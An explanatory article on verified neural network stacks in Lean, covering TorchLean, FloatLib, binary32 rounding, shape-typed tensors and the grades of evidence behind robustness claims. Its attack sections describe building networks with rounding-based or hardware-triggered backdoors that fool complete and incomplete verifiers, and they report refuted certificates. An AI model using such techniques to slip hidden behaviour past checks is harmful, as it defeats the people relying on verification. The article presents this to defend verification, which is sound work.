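# Verified neural network frameworks in Lean: floating-point arithmetic, backpropagation and certified robustness

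## What a verified neural network stack consists of

A verified neural network framework is software for building and running neural networks inside a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A claim like "no small change to this image alters the network's answer" can then be a theorem about the network's own code. In ordinary practice, engineers train a network in a library such as PyTorch, convert it to an exchange format, and give the converted copy to a separate verification tool. The tool's results apply to the copy, and engineers have to assume that the original behaves the same way.

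TorchLean is a broad recent attempt to close the "semantic gap" between the network someone runs and the network someone analyses (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). Six researchers at the California Institute of Technology, Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wrote it for the proof assistant Lean. They posted a paper, *TorchLean*, in February 2026 and revised it in May; the quoted phrase is from the revision. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper in its 2026 programme. The code also became public in May. Reservoir (2026), the package index for Lean, lists version 1.0 on 11 May, 1.1 on 28 May, 1.2 on 17 June and 1.3 on 14 July, with one more build on 4 August.

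*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), by three of the same six authors, followed in September with a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to approximate arithmetic on real numbers. In May, TorchLean had its own definition of 32-bit arithmetic and its own routines for graphics cards. According to its README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the November 2026 code instead takes configurable arithmetic from FloatLib and runs models on graphics cards through LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library. A theorem in the TorchLean paper therefore may not apply to the current code.

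### One classifier, from definition to claim

A small classifier from the TorchLean paper is enough to show where the two networks can come apart. It sorts handwritten digits from the scikit-learn collection, each an image of 8 by 8 grey pixels, so 64 numbers. From these it computes ten scores, one per digit,

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{64} W_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training has to find 640 weights $W$ and ten offsets $b$.

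Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and every training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Programs often keep running despite mistakes in these calculations. *Why Verification Matters*, a chapter of TorchLean's guide, gives the example of predictions with shape [batch, 1] and labels with shape [batch]. PyTorch expands both into a square table, which is called broadcasting, so a batch of 32 examples produces 1,024 differences instead of the intended 32. The training curve can still go down, but it tracks a different objective from the intended one.

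The next step is to export the network. One common method traces a single run and records the operations that occurred, so the exported copy lacks any branch that the run did not take. The export can also omit preprocessing. If the deployed program rescales the pixels first and the exported version does not, a change of 0.02 in a pixel means something different in the analysis than in use. Weights can also be transposed, with rows and columns swapped. Our classifier's 10-by-64 matrix would then have the wrong shape and fail to fit, but a 64-by-64 matrix inside a larger network would still fit. As TorchLean's guide points out, a verifier might then certify a different network from the one deployed.

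At inference, when the trained network runs on new images, the computer rounds as it adds the 64 products in each score, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and its libraries. The analysis usually treats these values as real numbers.

The stack also includes the claim to be verified. Certified robustness is a guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input in a stated region. For the digits, George and colleagues used the region of all images that differ from a test image by at most 0.02 in each pixel (an "$\ell_\infty$ ball" of radius 0.02). The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a checker written in Lean confirmed the guarantee for 318 of them.

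Because this network is linear, one can see what the guarantee amounts to. Suppose the right answer is $y$. Its lead over a rival digit $k$ can shrink by at most

$$0.02\sum_{j=1}^{64}\lvert W_{yj}-W_{kj}\rvert ,$$

which happens when every pixel moves 0.02 in the most harmful direction. If the lead is larger than this for all nine rivals, no image in the region changes the answer. Deeper networks have no formula this simple, and most of the machinery of neural network verification exists to find usable bounds for them.

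### What Lean checks

Lean is both a functional programming language and a proof assistant. A programmer can write a function that squares a whole number, run it, and prove in the same file that the result is never negative. The proof is data, and Lean's kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. The kernel rejects a flawed proof whether a person, a search procedure or a language model wrote it. Assumptions can still be hidden in the axioms. One proof-checking tool on Reservoir permits only three axioms by default, all of them standard in Lean.

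For the digits classifier, the theorem one would like has roughly the form that TorchLean's guide gives:

$$\forall x,\quad x\in B \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{margin}\big(\operatorname{denote}(g,\theta,x),\,y\big) > 0 .$$

Here $g$ is the network's structure, $\theta$ its weights, $B$ the region around the test image and $y$ the correct label. "Denote" is the mathematical function that the network computes, and the margin is the score of $y$ minus the highest score of any other label. The theorem covers every image in $B$, which no amount of testing can do.

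Each symbol also limits what the theorem covers. $\theta$ is the set of weights written down in Lean, so if the server loaded different weights, the theorem is about a different network. The function may be defined over real numbers rather than floating-point numbers. $B$ may be too small to matter. The theorem also doesn't establish accuracy on the next image, which would need a separate argument.

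To run a program, a compiler turns its definitions into machine code without the kernel's involvement. The gap between what the kernel checks and what the machine runs is especially large for floating-point numbers. According to the documentation of Lean's built-in 32-bit addition, as reproduced by LeanSearch, the function "does not reduce in the kernel" and compiles to C's addition operator. Lean's own page on 64-bit numbers also describes their addition as an opaque external function. The kernel therefore cannot establish even that 1.0 + 1.0 is 2.0 for these built-in numbers unless someone adds an assumption.

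Lean's built-in floating-point numbers rely on the machine's arithmetic, which varies between platforms. *Floating-Point Numbers* in the Lean Language Reference gives the example of NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), which has many bit patterns. The result of adding two NaNs can have different bit patterns on different platforms. TorchLean and FloatLib avoid this problem by defining their own floating-point arithmetic in Lean, both on the stored bits and as real arithmetic with rounding after each step.

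### Computation graphs and their meaning

One way to avoid the problems that can arise from keeping several copies of a network is to have every tool use the same object. In TorchLean, this object is a computation graph, which represents the network as a finite list of basic operations, each using only earlier results. Each entry records its operation, the earlier entries it needs, and the shape of its result.

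The meaning of a graph is the function one gets by working through the list from top to bottom, once one has chosen a kind of number to work with. George and colleagues write it $\llbracket G\rrbracket_\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the kind of number. The same list has a meaning over real numbers, over floating-point numbers and over intervals. Take a network with one input and one neuron, $\max(0,\,3x-0.25)$, where taking the maximum with zero is the common operation ReLU:

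| Entry | Real numbers | 32-bit floating point | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0 = x$ | 0.1 | 0.100000001… | [0.08, 0.12] |
| $v_1 = 3v_0$ | 0.3 | 0.300000012… | [0.24, 0.36] |
| $v_2 = v_1 - 0.25$ | 0.05 | 0.050000012… | [−0.01, 0.11] |
| $v_3 = \max(0, v_2)$ | 0.05 | 0.050000012… | [0, 0.11] |

The first two columns of numbers track a single input and differ in the eighth decimal place because 0.1 has no exact binary form. The last column covers every input within 0.02 of 0.1. Its final entry shows that the output for all of them lies between 0 and 0.11, which is the kind of bound used to build robustness proofs.

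A graph of this kind has no branches or loops that depend on the data. TorchLean handles a recurrent network, which applies the same step repeatedly along a sequence, by writing out the steps for a fixed length. George and colleagues prove that, for a restricted class of forward programs, a program and its graph give the same result or fail with the same error on every input. In May 2026, extending this theorem to arbitrary TorchLean programs was still future work. For models written in Python, the current software can capture a graph from PyTorch or JAX (Google's numerical library) and check its structure and types, but according to the TorchLean README, these checks "don't prove that it matches the Python program".

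### Shapes as part of the type

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. PyTorch stores a tensor's shape as runtime data, so it detects a mismatch only when the offending line runs, if at all. TorchLean makes the shape part of the tensor's type. `Tensor Float [4, 2]` is the type of tables with four rows and two columns, and `Tensor Float [2, 4]` is a different type, so Lean rejects one where a definition requires the other.

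The May paper builds the type up by recursion. A tensor with no dimensions is a single number. A tensor whose first dimension is $n$ is a function that takes an index below $n$ and returns a tensor of the remaining shape. Layers then have types as well, from an input shape to an output shape, and TorchLean's *Building Models With Layers* treats a whole model as a typed function of the same sort. Two layers fit together only if the shapes in the middle agree. Here is a model, in the notation of the current code, where they don't:

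```lean
def model :=
  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 64 128,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 64 10   -- the previous layer yields 128 values, not 64
  ]
```

Lean rejects this definition before any data has gone near it. With `nn.linear 128 10` in the last place, the shapes agree.

The same mechanism prevents the broadcasting accident from earlier, since [batch, 1] and [batch] are different types and TorchLean requires the programmer to write a reshape or broadcast explicitly. It also catches some transposed weights. In an example from TorchLean's *Tensors, Shapes, and DTypes*, a layer needs a weight of shape [3, 4], and the transposed version has shape [4, 3]. But a square matrix has the same type after transposition, so shape types don't catch the 64-by-64 case. They also don't catch a wrong activation function or stale weights. Data from files has no type until the program loads it, so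 TorchLean checks those dimensions at run time.

### Rounding in binary32

Binary32, called Float32 in most software, is the 32-bit format of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. An unstored leading 1 brings the precision to 24 bits. The format can therefore represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), but only the even ones between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$.

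When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the usual rule is to round to the nearest. In a tie, the winner is the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. Now take $2^{24}+1$. It lies exactly halfway between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$, and the tie goes to $2^{24}$. Adding another 1 leads to the same tie and the same result. Adding the two ones first avoids the tie altogether:

$$(2^{24}+1)+1 = 2^{24}, \qquad 2^{24}+(1+1) = 2^{24}+2 .$$

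Every addition here follows the standard. In real arithmetic both sums are $2^{24}+2$, so a theorem about real numbers cannot distinguish the two programs.

In the FloatLib paper, George and colleagues prove that rounding to nearest never moves a number by more than half the spacing between neighbouring representable numbers. The spacing just above $2^{24}$ is 2, so rounding there can move a number by at most 1. In both of the additions that went wrong, it moved the result by exactly 1.

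For the digits classifier, summing in a different order may change the last digits of a score. This is usually harmless because the answer depends only on which score is highest, but it can change the answer when two scores nearly tie. Researchers have constructed inputs on which rounding invalidates a verified robustness claim.

### Proved, checked, tested, assumed

Many links connect a theorem to a running classifier, and they have different kinds of support. George and colleagues sort their claims into proved, checked and "boundary", which covers whatever lies outside Lean. TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* also separates what has been tested from what is assumed. Together, these distinctions give four grades of support: proved, checked, tested and assumed.

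A claim is proved when Lean's kernel has accepted it as a theorem. For example, the TorchLean paper proves that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, returns the true derivative of the function a computation graph represents. This theorem is about real numbers, and it requires the derivative rule for each basic operation to be correct at the given input.

A claim is checked when a checking program has run and accepted a particular piece of data, as with the 318 digit images. Acceptance in one run is not a proof, though the word "verified" can suggest one. According to the current TorchLean README, a theorem about the network also requires a soundness theorem, which guarantees that whatever the checker accepts is true under stated conditions, and evidence of the acceptance that the kernel itself has checked.

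"Tested" means that someone compared outputs on sample inputs. This evidence can be weak. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko et al., November 2026) examined the five highest-ranked entries in a public contest for fast GPU routines, programs that run on a graphics card. The task was QR factorization, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular factor. All five entries had passed every accuracy test in the contest. On 1,050 test cases produced by the contest's generator and judged by its checker, the winning entry failed 155 times and the most reliable of the five failed three times. The slower baseline, which calls NVIDIA's standard routine, passed them all.

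Contests are a difficult setting for this because entrants have a reason to fit their code to the tests, and four of the five entries contained special code for matrices that the generator produces. The routine with three failures is more worrying for everyday use, because a random sample of 100 from those 1,050 cases would have missed all three about three times in four.

The grade "assumed" covers claims that people take on trust. The May paper gives this grade to the claim that real hardware agrees with the paper's Lean definition of binary32, which has to be settled separately for each target machine. The claim is probably true for a single addition on an ordinary processor, but it is much less obvious for a GPU library that uses its own order of summation. A robustness theorem about the deployed classifier depends on it in either case.

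## Attacks and bug studies: how verified networks have failed

Since 2020, several groups have looked for cases where a claim proved over real numbers is false for the running program. The earliest study used ordinary trained networks and a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers.

### Images at the edge of a guarantee

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For any image and region, a complete verifier should either prove that the label never changes or return an image on which it does. Incomplete verifiers, such as those based on CROWN (which bounds a network's values by linear functions of its input), may also return no answer. MIPVerify uses a commercial solver, Gurobi, to search the region for the image with the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the network is robust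 there. Gurobi computes in 64-bit floating point.

Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks to resist attack, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The first was provably robust on 94.63% of the digits for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the second on 44.73% of the photographs for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

The attack depends on near ties. Write $f(x)$ for the smallest margin in the region $B(x)$ around an image $x$:

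$$f(x)=\min_{x'\in B(x)}\operatorname{margin}(x').$$

This function is continuous, positive at a robust image and negative at an image that the network puts in another class. So for any given rounding error, there is a point between the two images where the function is positive but smaller than that error. At that point, the claim that the network is robust is true over the real numbers but may well be false in PyTorch.

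To find such points, Jia and Rinard dimmed a test image until MIPVerify still called it robust but no longer did so at a brightness factor about $10^{-7}$ lower. They used the verifier to find the image with the smallest margin in the region. Then they nudged its pixels at random by up to $2\times10^{-7}$, staying inside the region and keeping any nudge that lowered the margin PyTorch computed. They did this for 32 images from each dataset and for five ways in which PyTorch can compute a convolution, since each rounds differently. Out of 320 cases, 82 gave an image that refuted the verifier:

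| Convolution routine | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others and has larger rounding errors, which fits its place in the table. The figure of 82 mostly measures how well the search worked, because many failures came from the solver running out of time before it reached a close enough tie. In 35 cases the margin in PyTorch was already below $8.3\times10^{-7}$ before any nudging, and the attack succeeded in all of them. These results don't give a failure rate for ordinary test images, because Jia and Rinard tuned the brightness of every image to put it at the edge of robustness.

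They also ran CROWN on the 32 digits, and it proved robustness for 29 of the original images and none of the dimmed ones. CROWN overestimates how far the scores can move, and here the overestimate served as a safety margin.

Is that kind of slack always enough? Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, put the question to another incomplete method. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves, so the label is safe within distance $\varepsilon$ whenever

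$$\operatorname{margin}(x) > L\,\varepsilon .$$

In practice $L$ is an overestimate too. Tobler and colleagues had built a certifier of this type, proved it correct, and made it compute in exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding could make a certificate false. Murray found false certificates for all three of their image classifiers, but only at distances between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the distances normally used for these models (0.3 for the digits, measured as Euclidean distance over all pixels), Murray searched around every certified test image and found no counterexamples. The search could have missed some, but it is decent evidence that rounding rarely matters for networks like these on ordinary test images.

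### Networks built to fool a verifier

That reassurance assumes that nobody chose the network's weights to fool the verifier. But someone might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger, who controls the weights.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around a single neuron that adds a large number $\omega$, its negative, and 1. In 64-bit arithmetic with $\omega = 2^{54}$, the order matters:

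$$(\omega-\omega)+1 = 1, \qquad (\omega+1)-\omega = 0 .$$

The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. In the solver, proprietary heuristics determine the order of addition, and the 1 was lost. The neuron therefore works as a switch in the deployed network, but the verifier treats it as permanently off. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings with three different solvers behind MIPVerify, and the verifier failed to detect the switch every time.

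They then used the switch to add a backdoor to a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network's output shifts by one digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so normal testing never triggers the backdoor, but a change of 0.1 per pixel can. Every image the network classifies correctly therefore has a misclassified neighbour inside the region, and the correct adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the clean network.

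A weight of $2^{54}$ is easy to spot, but an attacker can spread it over 20 layers as a product of weights that average about 6.5. This version still fooled all three solvers in over 92% of trials. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing each weight at random by about one part in a billion. The two large terms then no longer cancel exactly, so the switch either stays off or becomes detectable by the verifier. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and in a perturbed network whose backdoor still worked, the verifier found the problem for 98.3% of test images. The defence is specific to this attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

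Incomplete verifiers are also vulnerable in this situation. Jia and Rinard designed a small network whose last comparison is between the constant $10^{-7}$ and a neuron whose maximum in real arithmetic is exactly zero. CROWN merges consecutive layers that act linearly into one to save time, which rounds differently from evaluating them in turn. CROWN certified the network, but for each of the five PyTorch routines, some inputs violated the certificate.

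Murray's version is the most worrying because it uses ordinary images. Murray added $10^6$ to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and corrected for it in the output layer. Over the real numbers, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In binary32, however, numbers just below $10^6$ are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal's detail before the output layer subtracts the offset. Constant offsets don't affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier could not detect the problem. It still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image with a different label. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Using the same change, Murray refuted 204 certificates on a clothing dataset (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

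Tobler and colleagues' proof is still valid, but its theorem assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, which is badly wrong for Murray's network. Constructions like these show that failure is possible at normal distances and normal accuracy. They don't show how many networks in circulation have such weights, though presumably very few have them by accident.

### Different answers on different machines

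Zombori's switch depends on a mistake in the verifier's own arithmetic that a more careful verifier would avoid. The attack by Szász and colleagues (2025) instead exploits the environment in which the network is deployed. As Murray describes it, features of that environment, such as its order of summation or its precision, trigger the backdoor. George and colleagues take from Szász and colleagues a distinction between theoretical soundness, where a verifier's positive answers are true of the network over real numbers, and practical soundness, where they are true of the deployed network.

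The order of addition can cause such a failure, as in the earlier sums near $2^{24}$. In binary32, $1+2^{24}-2^{24}$ gives 0 if the machine works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 either way. A network that multiplies this result by a large weight can label the same image differently on different machines. Tightening the bounds on the real-number function doesn't help, because those bounds were already correct. The verifier needs to know the order and precision of the operations or cover every possibility, and Zombori and colleagues point out that the number of ways to group a parallel sum can be exponential.

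The effect also occurs on commercial hardware. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, computed a sum whose exact value is 1 on two Nvidia graphics cards. The A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905. They then altered three standard image classifiers so that a chosen photograph would get different labels on different cards. In binary32 this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pairing of five devices, except that an A100 and a partitioned A100 gave bit-identical outputs on one of the classifiers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Nobody had verified these classifiers, but any robustness certificate covering the chosen photograph would be false on at least one of the two cards.

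Software can cause the same kind of difference without tampering. Deep-learning compilers translate a model into faster code, partly by merging and reordering its operations. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared three models before and after compilation with three compilers, on a processor and on a graphics card. The outputs changed slightly in all 18 settings, but no label changed on the 100 random inputs tested in each. A deliberate search, however, found patterns that can change the compiled model's prediction for 31 of 100 highly downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

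The two findings are compatible. Seeing no changes in 100 random inputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the real rate on natural inputs is probably much lower. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and a robustness theorem is supposed to cover those inputs too.

### How verifiers can allow for rounding

Rounding comes in at two points: when the verifier computes its bounds, and when the network runs. Outward rounding deals with the verifier's part. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. For $2^{24}+1$ in binary32, rounding both ends to the nearest number gives

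$$[\,2^{24},\;2^{24}\,],$$

which misses the true sum. Outward rounding gives

$$[\,2^{24},\;2^{24}+2\,],$$

which contains it. George and colleagues report a case of this kind in the May TorchLean paper, where ordinary 32-bit arithmetic collapsed the interval and TorchLean's own directed rounding enclosed the sum. Other tools have their own protection: the verifier PyRAT rounds its intervals outward, and Tobler and colleagues avoid the problem with exact fractions.

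A verifier must also allow for the largest rounding error the network itself could make, because an interval that contains the real-number result may not contain what the network computes after thousands of rounded operations. Murray lists a few tools that do this, such as DeepPoly and DeepZ. According to Murray, most of the others, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, assume real arithmetic for both the verifier's calculations and the network's.

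Accounting for the network's rounding can greatly reduce the share of images that a verifier certifies. Murray ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, in its 32-bit mode on five image classifiers. GPUPoly verified 90.46% of the test images for one and at most 0.02% for each of the others. Murray's own certifier rejects all the false certificates from the attacks. Its standard mode lowers the certified share from 95.74% to 95.50% on the digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10.

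Cheaper fixes are tempting. One could verify a network for changes of 0.1 and only claim 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing limits the verifier's error to so small a gap. They are more positive about restricting the network to coarse numbers. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, each exact product is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. As long as

$$s_0s_1 > 2E,$$

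where $E$ is a loose bound on the implementation's error, rounding the output to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. The price is that one has to train and run a different sort of network.

Another option is to analyse the floating-point code directly, instead of a real-number model, with tools made for ordinary C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a tool can catch. The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases over the real numbers. In binary32, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.00000286 gives a lower output, roughly 0.93749994. This happens because adding 1 to the second input gives a value halfway between two representable numbers, which is rounded up, making the denominator slightly too large.

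Manino and colleagues ran eight of the tools on 912 programs whose correct verdicts were known in advance. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so roughly one in five definite verdicts was wrong.

### Faults without an attacker

The Manino benchmark is one of the few counts of verifier errors on networks not designed to exploit a particular tool. There are also scattered reports of errors. Jia and Rinard note that users had seen MIPVerify and an older verifier, Reluplex, occasionally return wrong results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify had produced NaNs on networks with some connections removed.

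Most faults in machine-learning code are more mundane. George and colleagues draw on surveys of real bugs by Islam and colleagues (2019) and Humbatova and colleagues (2020), and on a study of compiler bugs by Shen and colleagues (2021). The faults they take from this work include wrong tensor shapes, unintended broadcasting, bad padding, leaky masks, and preprocessing that differs between training and use. A survey by Wu and colleagues (2021) found that shape faults are among the most common and often crash the program. Such surveys count only the bugs that somebody noticed and recorded. A crash is easy to notice, whereas a wrong mask that leaves the accuracy plausible may stay in the code for years. The surveys therefore probably overstate the share of shape faults among all bugs. Silent faults matter more for verification, because a verifier will still certify the wrong function.

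The TorchLean paper has three small examples of silent faults. George and colleagues built them as illustrations, so they are not evidence of how often such bugs occur.

The first is a broadcast along the wrong axis. A classifier produces a table of scores $X$ with one row per image and one column per class, and should add an offset $b$ to each column:

$$Y_{ij}=X_{ij}+b_j \qquad\text{but the faulty program computes}\qquad Y_{ij}=X_{ij}+b_i .$$

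With ten digits and a batch of ten images, both versions run. The faulty one adds the same number to all ten scores of an image, so the classifier picks the same digit as it would without offsets. With a batch of 32, the faulty version would crash. TorchLean makes every broadcast an explicit operation with its own type. If the batch size is left as a variable, Lean rejects the faulty definition because it cannot match ten offsets to an unknown number of rows. If the batch size is fixed at ten, both versions have the same shapes and type checking doesn't catch the error.

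The second example concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The attention operation combines information from different positions, and a mask $M$ has to block the future ones:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\le i\\ -\infty & j>i.\end{cases}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables computed from the tokens, $d$ is a scaling constant, and softmax turns each row into non-negative weights that sum to one. An entry of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero. If the condition is off by one and allows $j\le i+1$, position $i$ can read the token it is supposed to predict. The training loss then looks excellent, but the model does badly when generating text because the next token doesn't exist yet. A stale entry in the cache of earlier keys and values can cause a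 similar leak.

TorchLean includes the mask in its definition of attention, so a programmer can state the missing property that if two sequences agree up to position $i$, their outputs at position $i$ must be equal. The programmer still has to think of stating it. Shape types can't detect a leaky mask because it has the same shape as a correct one.

The third example is numerical. Classifiers usually train on the logarithm of the softmax, which for scores $z$ is

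$$z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Take two scores, 89 and 87. The largest finite binary32 number is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and $e^{89}$ is about $4.5\times10^{38}$, so the exponential overflows to infinity and the result for the first class is $-\infty$. A program that computes the softmax first and takes the logarithm afterwards divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score, $m$, before taking exponentials:

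$$z_i-m-\log\sum_j e^{z_j-m}.$$

This gives $-\log(1+e^{-2})$, or about $-0.127$, without overflow. Over the real numbers, the two formulas are equal for every input, so any theorem about real numbers that holds for one also holds for the other, as with the two orders of summation.

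## Proofs about single floating-point operations

The two formulas for the logarithm of the softmax differ only in how they round and overflow, so distinguishing them in a proof requires a definition of floating-point arithmetic in Lean's logic. A good definition matches real computers bit for bit, but bits are awkward to reason about. The usual solution is to write one definition on bits and another on real numbers, and prove that they agree.

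### Representable numbers as a grid

The mathematics behind the Lean projects comes from Flocq, a library that Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond presented in 2011 for the proof assistant Coq. As George and colleagues describe it in the FloatLib paper, the theory starts with a grid of representable real numbers and introduces bits later. A radix $\beta$ and an exponent function $\varphi$ determine the grid. The radix is 2 for binary formats, and the exponent function sets the gap between neighbouring numbers at each order of magnitude.

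Take a nonzero real number $x$ and let $e$ be the integer for which

$$\beta^{e-1}\le |x|<\beta^{e}.$$

The gap near $x$ is $\beta^{c(x)}$, where $c(x)=\varphi(e)$. Dividing $x$ by the gap gives the scaled significand, $x\,\beta^{-c(x)}$, and $x$ is on the grid exactly when this is a whole number. Changing $\varphi$ changes the kind of format:

| $\varphi(e)$ | Resulting format |
|---|---|
| $e_{\min}$ | Fixed point, with the same gap everywhere |
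| $e-P$ | $P$ digits of precision at every magnitude |
| $\max(e-P,\;e_{\min})$ | $P$ digits of precision until the gap reaches its minimum, $\beta^{e_{\min}}$ |

Binary32 uses $\max(e-24,\,-149)$. The gaps between its numbers shrink as the numbers approach zero, until the gaps reach $2^{-149}$ and stay that size. This is called gradual underflow. Nonzero numbers smaller than $2^{-126}$ in magnitude have fewer than 24 significant bits and are called subnormal.

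Rounding then comes down to a decision about a whole number:

$$R(x)=\operatorname{rnd}\!\left(x\,\beta^{-c(x)}\right)\beta^{c(x)} .$$

In the usual mode, $\operatorname{rnd}$ rounds to the nearest whole number, with ties going to the even one. Using the floor or the ceiling instead gives the directed rounding that interval methods need. For $x=0.1$, which lies between $1/16$ and $1/8$, $e$ is $-3$ and $c(x)$ is $-27$. The scaled significand is $0.1\times 2^{27}=13{,}421{,}772.8$, which rounds to 13,421,773. Dividing by $2^{27}$ gives about 0.10000000149, the number a binary32 program stores for 0.1.

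The error bound follows almost immediately. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes the scaled significand by at most one half, so

$$|R(x)-x|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\beta^{c(x)} .$$

For binary formats, George and colleagues also prove a bound on the relative error. In binary32 it is

$$\frac{|R(x)-x|}{|x|}\le 2^{-24}\qquad\text{when } |x|\ge 2^{-126},$$

because the gap is then $2^{e-24}$ and $|x|$ is at least $2^{e-1}$. Closer to zero, only the absolute bound survives. For instance, $0.4\times2^{-149}$ rounds to 0, which is a relative error of 100%.

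The theory puts conditions on $\varphi$ so that neighbouring pieces of the grid fit together. For example, a number just below 1 can round up to 1, which belongs to the next order of magnitude and has to be on the grid there too. The grid has no upper limit, so $R$ is defined for every real number, however large. This keeps the theorems short, but it also means that $R$ can return numbers that 32 bits can't store.

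### TorchLean's two models of binary32

The May 2026 TorchLean paper gives two definitions of floating-point arithmetic, one on bits and one on real numbers. The bit-level model, IEEE32Exec, works on 32-bit words and covers subnormal numbers, infinities, NaNs and both zeros (IEEE 754 distinguishes $+0$ from $-0$). George and colleagues wrote it as ordinary Lean functions, so one can run it and prove theorems about it in Lean.

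FP32 is the rounded-real model. Its values are real numbers, and each operation rounds the exact real result to the binary32 grid. According to TorchLean's reference documentation page *NN.Floats.FP32.Core*, FP32 uses a Flocq-style exponent function, and IEEE32Exec handles special values. A more general model, NF, lets the user choose the radix, exponent function and rounding rule.

A proof about addition in IEEE32Exec has to follow shifts, carries and the packing of fields into a word. In FP32, the same proof can start from the half-gap inequality and continue with ordinary algebra. But FP32 can't describe what a program does after it produces an infinity, and it is meant for proofs rather than for running networks. The paper's code lets a programmer write a model once using the type name `Float32` and choose separately which arithmetic that name refers to, with the bit-level IEEE32Exec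 as the default.

A theorem connects the two. Let $\operatorname{toReal}$ read a finite 32-bit word as the real number it stands for, and write $\oplus$ for addition in IEEE32Exec. On finite executions, where no operation produces an infinity or a NaN,

$$\operatorname{toReal}(x\oplus y)=\operatorname{Round}_{32}\big(\operatorname{toReal}(x)+\operatorname{toReal}(y)\big).$$

The same equation holds for subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum. It also extends to expressions built from these operations, with one rounding for each:

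$$\operatorname{toReal}\big((x\oplus y)\oplus z\big)=\operatorname{Round}_{32}\Big(\operatorname{Round}_{32}\big(\operatorname{toReal}(x)+\operatorname{toReal}(y)\big)+\operatorname{toReal}(z)\Big).$$

With this theorem, someone can run a network in IEEE32Exec and reason about the run in FP32.

Overflow is left out because FP32 and IEEE32Exec handle it differently. Let $M$ be the largest finite binary32 number, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and consider $(M+M)-M$. The grid behind FP32 has no largest number, so it contains $2M$ and FP32 returns $M$. IEEE32Exec overflows at the addition and returns infinity, as real hardware does. Since $M$ is an ordinary binary32 number, checking only FP32's final answer would miss the overflow, so every intermediate result has to be finite.

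IEEE 754 makes $0/0$ a NaN, which corresponds to no real number. Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, because its functions must return a value for every input. A rounded-real model would therefore continue with 0 where the machine has a NaN. Reading machine words as real numbers also loses the sign of zero, but this is mostly harmless on finite executions. The sign matters mainly when a program divides by zero, which the theorem already rules out.

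For an ordinary small classifier, finiteness is easy to prove. If no pixel or weight exceeds 1,000 in absolute value, a sum of 64 products is at most about 64 million, far below $M$. The finiteness condition is much more restrictive for programs with exponentials, such as the naive log-softmax, which overflows at a score of 89. The theorem does not apply to a run that overflows, although IEEE32Exec can still show what happens in it.

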